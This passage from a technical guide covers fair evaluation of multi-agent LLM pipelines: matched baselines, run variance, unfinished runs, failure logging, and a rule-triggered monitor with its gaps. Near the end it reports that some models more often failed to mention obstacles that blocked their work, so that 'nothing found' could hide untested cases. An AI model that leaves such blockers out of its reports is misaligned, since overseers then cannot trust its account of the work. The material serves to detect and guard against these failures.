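Two different designs can rarely match on all six, so the designer has to choose which to match, and that choice changes the baseline a great deal. The next table uses the pump team with ten worker calls from the cost estimates, without caching, and shows how large each simpler design must be to use at least as much as the team. Each independent draft reads the 2,000-token prompt and writes 1,000 tokens.

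| Resource matched | Used by the team | Rounds for the loop | Independent drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 176,200 | 9 | 59 |
| Cost | $0.45 | 8 | 33 |
| Time, one call after another | 286 seconds | 7 | 13 |

A team might beat 13 drafts and lose to 59, so a designer who sees the results before choosing whether to match cost or time can also choose which system wins. Matching cost makes sense for overnight batches, and matching time for a tool that keeps someone waiting. Drafts can also run in parallel, so all 59 might be ready in about 22 seconds.

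For short answers, a majority vote can combine the samples. For lists and reports, PACE instead recommends one further call that reads all the samples and writes the final version. That call also uses tokens, so 44 pump drafts plus a merge would match the team's token total.

Logs can overstate what a run costs. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a leaderboard that reported exactly twice the true cost for 70 of 134 runs because its software counted each call's usage twice, once from the call and once from the log entry that wrapped it. Nested teams produce many such wrappers, so the designer should compare the logged total with the provider's bill before relying on it.

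### When a lead counts as a gain

PACE credits a team with a gain only if the team beats a baseline that used at least as much of the matched resource. A gain is ruled out only if a baseline did as well as the team while using no more of that resource.

| | Team scores higher | Team scores the same or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline used more | A gain over that baseline | Undetermined |
| Baseline used the same | A gain over that baseline | No gain |
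| Baseline used less | Undetermined | No gain |

This rule does not settle some of the best evidence for supervised teams on long tasks. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) compares a single agent with a team in which a manager divides coding work among two or four agents, each with its own copy of the code, and merges the results. The tasks were reproducing research papers and writing Python libraries.

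| Task and model | Single agent's score | Team's score | Team's cost relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 times |
| Papers, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 2.4 times |
| Papers, GLM 4.7 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 1.7 times |
| Libraries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 4.3 times |
| Libraries, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 57.0 | 2.8 times |
| Libraries, GLM 4.7 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 2.9 times |

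Geng and Neubig also doubled the single agent's cap from 100 to 200 iterations, which barely changed its scores. But a higher cap adds no work if the agent stops before reaching it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the single agent averaged 67 iterations on the papers and 85 on the libraries under the original cap, while the team averaged 168 and 313.

A better test would run the single agent several times and have a program keep the version that passes the most tests. For Claude on the libraries, five runs would cost slightly more than the team. Repeated runs can be a strong baseline. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a coding agent that solved 34.4% of software issues on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts. A real pipeline would gain less, because its tests won't always identify the right attempt. MiniMax's gain from 10.5 to 36.1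 may well hold up in this comparison, but Claude's six-point gain at 4.3 times the cost is much less certain.

A team can also lead because it has better tools. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a stock-price task that divides neatly among agents, and an expert-designed team for it. With GPT-5, the team scored 96.5%, while a five-sample vote at a similar cost scored 57.0%. However, an ordinary Python program directed the team's agents and worked out the final comparison, and the single agent had no such program. The result is a good reason to use the team and program together, but without a test of a single agent using the same program, it can't show how much of the gain came from having several agents.

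The same paper also tested six systems that design their own teams automatically. A five-sample vote usually matched or beat them, often at less than a tenth of the cost. One of these systems produced 14 final workflows, half of which just ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers.

Trying many team designs and reporting the best one inflates the result further. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated choosing among 20 designs that had no real advantage, and found a false gain 24.6% of the time when the analysis did not account for the search.

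### The equal-token pool

For a debate, in which agents answer and then revise after reading one another's answers, PACE has a formula for the number of independent samples that use the same tokens. Let one sample read a prompt of p tokens and write l tokens, and let r = l/(p + l) be the share it writes. K agents debating for T rounds make KT calls, each costing at least as much as one sample. From the second round on, each agent also reads the latest messages of the K − 1 others, and each message costs r of a sample. The pool of samples is therefore:

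k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

With three agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, this gives a pool of 6 + 1 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 9 samples. If the debate were compared with only three samples, one per agent, it would use three times as many tokens as the baseline. If the agents also reread their own earlier messages, the pool grows to 10.5, so showing that debate helps would require a comparison with eleven samples.

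The formula doesn't fit a supervised team because the supervisor adds calls and the agents may read very different histories. The designer can instead divide the team's measured token count by that of one sample, as in the pump table.

Some baselines need no extra calls. The first answers in a debate are independent samples, so a program can take a vote on them before the discussion starts. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, five copies of a small Llama model debated multiple-choice questions for three rounds. A vote on their first answers would have used 78.4% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

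### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these rules to nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system had beaten a single greedy answer, which a model produces by always choosing the most likely next token. In 53 of those comparisons, the lead disappeared when the baseline combined several samples instead. Only 15 of those 53 leads over the greedy answer had been larger than chance would readily explain.

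The multi-agent systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than sampled or resource-matched baselines, and they scored higher in about a quarter of comparisons.

These figures are a good reason to include a sampled baseline, but they are a poor estimate of how often supervised teams help. Most of the comparisons involve debate and short answers, where voting is easy, rather than supervisors directing long tasks with tools. Only 18 of the 516 configurations come from Kim and colleagues' tool-based tests, while 180 come from one study of debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also chose the studies without a systematic search, and six of the nine began as sceptical audits.

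### Single agents with the same thinking budget

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with five kinds of team, each given the same total number of thinking tokens, on questions that require linking several facts. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, one agent handled each step, and another combined the results. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over four models and two sets of questions.

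| Thinking budget in tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

With budgets of 500 tokens or more, the single agent matched or beat the teams on average. Debate trailed by much less at large budgets, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro it sometimes scored a few points higher than the single agent. But the budget was an upper limit, and the teams used more of it than the single agent did. On one set of questions with a 10,000-token budget, a Qwen model used about 1,300 thinking tokens as a single agent and 4,100 in a debate, but scored higher as a single agent.

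The teams' lead at 100 tokens is hard to interpret. Tran and Kiela say that a budget this small allows no useful reasoning, and Gemini models don't keep strictly to the budget. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed about 180 tokens of reasoning as a single agent and 560 as a sequential team, although both had a budget of 100. Some of the team's advantage may therefore come from extra reasoning.

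#### Why one agent should do at least as well

Tran and Kiela support the result with an argument from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that reach the team's final agent. If the team produces M from C alone, the data processing inequality gives:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An agent with C could write the messages itself and answer exactly as the team would, so the lowest error rate achievable from C is no higher than the lowest achievable from M.

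The argument makes three assumptions. First, it assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside C. This is false if workers run searches or hold documents that the single agent can't see. Second, it assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context, but real models overlook details in long texts. Third, it compares the best possible answers, whereas a real model has limited computation and may do better when several agents work through the same text.

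Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a case where the first assumption fails by giving each of five agents only part of the evidence. Debate reached 18.2% accuracy, while a vote over 30 separate answers reached 1.0% with almost the same number of tokens. Communication may have helped, but debate still scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The same model scored 92.5% in a single call when it had all the evidence. When all the evidence can go in one context, a single call is therefore worth trying before building a team.

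To test the second assumption, Tran and Kiela masked or replaced some of the tokens in a Qwen model's input text, with a thinking budget of 1,000 tokens. The single agent led when they altered 30% of the tokens, and the sequential team led at 70%. When they deleted 70% of the tokens instead, the single agent kept a small lead, and it also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences.

This suggests that teams can help when misleading text derails a single line of reasoning. It is weaker evidence about long or messy documents, because the damage was to the model's reasoning, not the question. The sequential team could also recover between steps, since each agent wrote a fresh result for the next to read.

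### How many runs to repeat

Even identical designs can score differently. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) ran agents on 100 customer-service tasks under settings that should have made no difference on the first attempt. Two of these set-ups differed by 10 percentage points in one series of runs and did not differ in the next. Another pair differed by 18 points, then by 3 in the opposite direction. Seven of ten recently published gains from multi-agent coordination are smaller than the differences they saw. Those gains come from other models and tasks, so they may still be real, but a single series of runs can't confirm them.

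Larger samples reduce the problem but don't remove it. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their coding agents ten times on 500 tasks, and the best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model's choices predictable, didn't help. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each design needs about nine runs for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain, and about 36 for the same chance of detecting a one-point gain.

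Few designers can do that, so they should look for larger gains and compare the designs on the same tasks. Tran and Kiela's results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show why using the same tasks helps. With a 1,000-token budget, the single agent and the sequential team were both right on 265 questions and both wrong on 714. The comparison depends on the other 196 questions, of which the single agent got 124 right and the team got 72. Two equally good designs would produce a split that uneven less than once in a thousand comparisons.

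Repeated runs of one task aren't separate tasks, so the designer should average them before comparing the two systems. It also helps to check whether a single task has an outsized effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 5.4-point lead that included a 30-point advantage on one task. The lead shrank to 0.35 points with repeated runs.

### Runs that never finish

Suppose a team scores 0.80 on the runs it finishes and a loop scores 0.70. If the team finishes 70% of its runs and the loop 98%, and unfinished runs score zero, the loop performs better overall, averaging about 0.69 across all runs compared with 0.56 for the team.

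| | Completion rate | Score on finished runs | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised team | 70% | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Two-agent loop | 98% | 0.70 | 0.686 |

To match the loop's overall score of 0.686, the team would have to finish about 86% of its runs at its current average of 0.80, or average 0.98 on the 70% it finishes now. The 0.80 may also overstate the team's quality, because the tasks a team finishes are often the easier ones. If the loop also scored 0.80 on those tasks, it would need to average only 0.42 on the rest to reach 0.686 overall.

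This problem is often hard to see in published scores. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents and found that none reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the main score. It also regraded saved outputs, and changing only the reporting rule moved some scores by as much as 20.9 percentage points.

Some runs fail for reasons that have little to do with the design, such as an outage at the model provider. *Async-RBench* (2026) sensibly reruns an attempt only after a documented infrastructure fault, never because of a low score, and keeps the result of any run that exhausts its budget. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) likewise counts timeouts and running out of memory as the agent's failures. It also lists the runs it replaced, including 215 lost to API failures, alongside its 768 scored runs.

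That list is especially useful for comparing a team with a loop. If 1% of calls fail and nothing retries them, at least one call will fail in about 10% of ten-call loop runs and 19% of 21-call team runs. Replacing all the failed runs would hide this disadvantage, which the team will also have in production.

#### When partial credit is fairer

Partial credit is fairer when the user could use an unfinished result. A pump list that covers the seals and marks the bearings as missing has some value, but half a program may have none. The simplest rule is to grade what the pipeline would have delivered. A draft returned at the limit gets a score, but if the user would have seen only an error, the score is zero, even if the logs contain a good draft.

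*AgentTime* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its graders score the files a run leaves behind, but give zero to a run that was supposed to submit an answer and didn't.

In the example above, the team would tie with the loop if the unfinished results of both designs averaged 0.45. The designer should therefore choose the rule for unfinished results before the test and apply it to both designs.

### Limits that favour one design

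A default limit can decide the comparison regardless of quality, because it may allow one design more rounds than the other. For example, LangGraph's default limit of 25 steps allows the pump loop twice as many rounds as the supervised team. Time limits similarly allow slower designs fewer rounds.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) measured this effect on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks. More than half of failed attempts had run out of time. With GPT-5.4, the Codex agent scored about 20 percentage points higher than the Terminus-2 agent under the standard time limits, but allowing up to 32 times as long closed most of that gap. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the longer limits cut the gap from 30 points to 5. Codex's lead under the standard limits came mainly from being faster rather than more capable.

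A designer can separate speed from ability by running the comparison twice, once with the limits planned for production and once with generous ones. The choice of which design to deploy should be based on the results under the production limits. If the team wins only with generous limits, making it faster or giving it more time may be worthwhile. If it loses under both, more time is unlikely to help.

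## Finding failures in a running pipeline

A pipeline can fail without raising an error. Its agents may keep working without changing anything, or they may return a well-organized report with a part missing. The final answer rarely reveals either problem, so the program that runs the agents has to log enough detail to detect them.

### What to log

For each call, the program should record the agent, the call that started it, the brief, the stop reason, the tokens used and any tool errors. It should also save the version number of the shared output, the number of valid items and the objections still open. With these records, ordinary code can detect most cases of four common failures.

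| Failure | What appears in the log | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | Token use rises, but the output and the count of valid items stay the same | Set the item aside and work on another |
| Repeated delegation | Workers get similar briefs after earlier ones returned nothing new | Change the brief or the tools, or report the gap |
| Result lost in a summary | A worker's item is absent from the merged report | Have a program join the lists |
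| Partial result passed on as complete | A worker hit a limit or an error, but the report doesn't mention it | Mark the part as missing and rerun it |

Numbering the items makes lost results easy to find. If the seal worker returns eight numbered failures and the supervisor's merged list includes only six, a program can flag the missing two. The supervisor must then restore them or explain why it left them out. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists a similar fault as "delegation without integration".

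Repeated delegation is harder to detect because the wording of the briefs can change. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces a run that started from a photo of dogs in harnesses. The agents had to identify the harness brand, find a story its website had added on 8 December 2022, and name the meat mentioned in it. A manager sent three search agents in turn. The first paged through a blog ten times, the second turned to archived pages, and the third ran eight web searches. All three searched for a brand called RC Pets, and the run ended with "Unable to determine".

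In a second run, the agents found the story on the website of a different brand, Ruffwear, and the meat was bacon. The three briefs in the failed run changed where to search but kept the wrong brand, so a check for identical briefs would have missed the repetition. A better warning sign is two workers in a row returning nothing new. The supervisor should then question what the briefs have in common before delegating again.

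### The rejection loop

A pipeline can also get stuck because of the rule that chooses what to work on next. Rodriguez (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, compared five ways of scheduling meetings, with 270 runs of each. Small Qwen models proposed changes to two-hour blocks of a timetable. A run succeeded if, within 50 time steps ("ticks"), it placed every meeting without double-booking anyone.

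The design Rodriguez calls hierarchical always worked on the block with the worst score and kept a change only if it improved that score. After a rejected change, the same block was still the worst, so the system chose it again. In 180 of the 270 runs (66.7%), it applied no changes. Across all its runs, it accepted only 173 of 13,460 proposals.

The parallel design worked on several blocks at once and tested the proposals on copies of the timetable, so one difficult block could not delay the others.

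| | Runs solved | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel design | 48.5% | 617,000 |
| Conversation between agents | 11.1% | 161,000 |
| Hierarchical design | 1.5% | 38,000 |
| Blocks in fixed order, changes not checked | 0.4% | 46,000 |

This is weak evidence against supervised teams, because the hierarchical design was a single agent proposing one change per tick. Rodriguez partly blames the extra calls a manager makes, but the hierarchical design used fewer tokens than the design that took the blocks in order. The parallel design also used 16 times as many tokens per run as the hierarchical one.

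The selection rule is a more likely cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it either. The fixed-order design never got stuck on one block and still solved only one run, perhaps because it also applied changes that made the timetable worse. A fairer test of the rule would take the blocks in turn and check each change, but none of the five designs did both.

The low acceptance rate also matters. If every proposal had the same 1.3% chance of acceptance, about 52% of runs would still make no change in 50 ticks, which would account for most of the 66.7%. But the rate was probably so low partly because the rule kept choosing the hardest block.

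The simple fix is to cap the attempts on each item. After two rejections, the program sets the item aside and moves to the next-worst one. It tries all the others before returning to that item, preferably with a stronger model or different instructions.

Suppose a list has 20 faulty items. One is impossible to fix, and each of the other 19 has a 50% chance of being fixed at each attempt. If the impossible item always ranks worst, the original rule fixes nothing in 50 attempts. With a cap of two attempts per item, the program tries every item within 40 attempts and fixes about 14.

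Rodriguez did not test such a cap. The systems switched to a larger model after 21 ticks without progress, but a run that never progressed would have used the largest of the three models only for its last eight ticks. In a supervised team, the same loop can arise if the supervisor keeps sending back the weakest section without moving on to the rest of the report.

### How completion falls as the team grows

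Even if no agent gets stuck in a loop, a larger team is more likely to have at least one worker stopped by an error or a limit. If each worker finishes with probability q, independently of the others, all n workers finish with probability q^n. The next table uses q = 0.97.

| Workers | All finish | All finish, with one retry each | At most one is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
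| 9 | 76% | 99.2% | 97.2% |
| 27 | 44% | 97.6% | 80.6% |

If the merge needs every result, fewer than half of the runs with 27 workers can finish without retries. For 95% of them to do so, each worker would have to finish 99.8% of the time.

The retry column is a best case because its figures are correct only if a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That is a reasonable assumption for a brief network fault, but a worker whose list is too long for its output cap will probably fail again.

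If the merge accepts one missing result, the completion rate for 27 workers rises from 44% to about 81%, but all of the added runs produce incomplete reports. If it accepts any number of missing results, every run may appear to finish even though 56% of the reports are missing at least one result. A designer should therefore report full and partial completions separately.

The share of workers that finished can also overstate how much of the work is done. Suppose 26 workers find five failures each, while the motor worker has 40 to report and hits its token cap. If the merge drops its result, 96% of the workers have finished, but the list contains only 130 of the 170 failures, or 76%. Workers with the most to report are often the most likely to hit a cap, so the missing results may be the most important.

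Nested teams can hide missing work. In a tree with three levels of delegation and three branches at each, a low-level supervisor that loses one worker can still return a report. The top supervisor then receives a report from each of its three branches, and nothing appears to be missing. Each merge should pass up the number of original tasks that finished and the names of those that didn't, such as "26 of 27 finished, motor windings missing". An ordinary program should carry this information to the final report so that no model can drop it from a summary.

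### Sorting the causes

A log entry can show what went wrong without showing why. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) from a close reading of 150 run records. It sorts failures into 14 types in three groups. The human annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model then helped label a much larger set of records from seven agent frameworks.

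| MAST group | Share of failures | Examples | Likely sign in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Agents ignore the task's requirements, repeat steps or have no clear stopping condition | No progress, repeated delegation |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Agents withhold information or ignore one another's input | Result lost in a summary |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Agents stop too early or check the result badly | Partial result passed on as complete |

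These shares come from the October 2025 version of the paper and are based on 1,642 run records. Some later work, including *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), quotes an older split of 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, which is based on only 210 records.

The size of the system design group is a reason to check the roles, instructions and stopping conditions before paying for a better model. But the shares are a poor forecast for a current pipeline, because the records come from older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The shares also measure only how failures are divided among the groups, not how often runs fail.

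The same symptom can have different causes. A supervisor may lose a worker's result because its instructions require a very short summary, which is a design fault, or because it ignores what the worker sent. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes a finer classification of faulty hand-offs that separates missing data, drifting references, corrupted messages and agents that lack a needed ability.

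Verification failures can be hard to notice because the output looks confident. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline that produced a confident probability even though its later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

Failed runs often contain several linked errors, so fixing the most visible one may not help. In *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026), a model repairs an early error and the run continues from there with the original tool results. If a later error disappears, the early one probably caused it. A designer can similarly return to a checkpoint, fix the earliest suspected error and rerun the rest.

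Models are still unreliable at finding these errors in long records. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score for naming both the type and the location of errors was 4.6 out of 100 on general assistant tasks. A map of which errors tend to lead to others raised it to 9.5, but on software tasks the score was zero with or without the map. The map was built from the same set of records used in the test, so the gain may be smaller on new records. A person should therefore read a sample of the logs. The sample should include successful runs, because a good final result can hide failed coordination, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) calls "illusory coordination".

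### A monitor that steps in during a run

Some failures are worth catching before the run ends. Lin and colleagues built a monitor called SupervisorAgent, which watches the other agents but doesn't assign their work. To save tokens, it calls a model only when simple rules detect a possible problem. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the main triggers were:

- a tool or program returns an error
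- an agent has taken eight steps, or any multiple of eight
- an agent's last five tool calls are identical
- a tool result is longer than 3,000 characters

The model can then approve the step, add a hint, rewrite the tool result or start a separate check. It can give at most two hints per sub-task, so the monitor doesn't get stuck in a loop of its own.

The next table shows the results on GAIA with GPT-4.1. The token counts include the monitor's own usage, about 15% of the total.

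| | Correct answers | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 50.9% | 528,000 | 234 s |
| Full monitor | 50.9% | 371,000 | 321 s |
| Monitor without shortening of tool results | 49.7% | 444,000 | 236 s |

The full monitor used 30% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy, but each task took 37% longer. Almost all of the delay and nearly half of the token saving came from shortening long tool results. A designer who mainly wants to catch errors and loops could leave out the shortening and still save 16% of the tokens. The two versions differ in accuracy by only about two questions out of 165.

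Lin and colleagues also report a 50% saving on the 30 tasks that used the most tokens. If they selected those tasks from the runs without a monitor, part of that saving is probably regression to the mean.

The monitor can also fail. It can omit or invent details when it shortens very long tool results, some of which exceeded 200,000 characters in one framework. Its hints sometimes fail to break a loop. Weaker models make more basic errors, so they trigger the monitor more often, which reduces the savings. The rules can miss subtle reasoning mistakes, so stronger models may trigger the monitor too rarely.

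The rules also leave gaps that a designer should cover. An agent that alternates between two useless searches never makes five identical calls in a row, so only the check at every eighth step can catch it. The monitor can give only two hints, and the agent may keep looping after the second. A program could then end the sub-task and return the work as partial. It should also cap how often the manager can delegate the same job, since each new sub-task allows two more hints.

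### When "nothing found" means "not searched"

An undetected early stop is especially harmful in safety testing, research and review, where finding nothing is a meaningful result. A safety test that stops halfway can report no problems, just as a complete test can, and a reader may then treat the untested cases as safe.

A test may stop early because of the problem it was meant to find. For example, a program that hangs on a certain input can use up the tester's time limit. If the pipeline drops that test and merges the rest, the report omits the one case that failed. The pipeline should label an unfinished test as untested and never count it as passed.

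Asking agents whether they finished is not enough to find failures, because they may not mention what blocked them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under "Blocker Deception".

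OpenAI found that added instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Developers who use the models in other pipelines may need to write similar instructions. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers also complained of unproductive loops and tasks that ended too soon, although OpenAI believes that some of these testers missed last-minute improvements.

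These omissions matter more in a supervised team, because the supervisor often reads only the worker's report. If a worker can't open one of ten safety records and reports only that it found no problems, the supervisor may conclude that all ten are clean. A program can prevent this by using the log to list every failed tool call and missing file, attaching the list to the worker's report, and requiring an explanation for each entry.

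Planted faults can test how well a pipeline finds problems. Before a review, the designer adds known errors to a copy of the material and counts how many the pipeline reports. If it misses several, a report of no further problems is weak evidence that none remain. Finding them all is stronger evidence, but a pipeline that finds 20 out of 20 could still miss up to about 14% of similar faults, at the 95% confidence level. Real faults may also be harder to find than planted ones.

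### A checklist for accepting a run

A run that fails one of these checks may still be useful, but the pipeline should deliver it as partial and name the gap.

1. Every agent ended by its own stopping rule. The report names any that hit a limit, returned a truncated reply or stopped with an error.
2. The number of finished tasks matches the number assigned at the lowest level of the team.
3. Every item a worker returned is in the final output or on a list of exclusions with reasons.
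4. The report explains every failed tool call and missing file in the log.
5. The report lists every item that the pipeline set aside after repeated rejections.
6. The delivered version is the one that the critic or verifier approved, with no later changes.
7. A report of "nothing found" states what the agents searched, what they left out and how many planted faults they found in a recent test.
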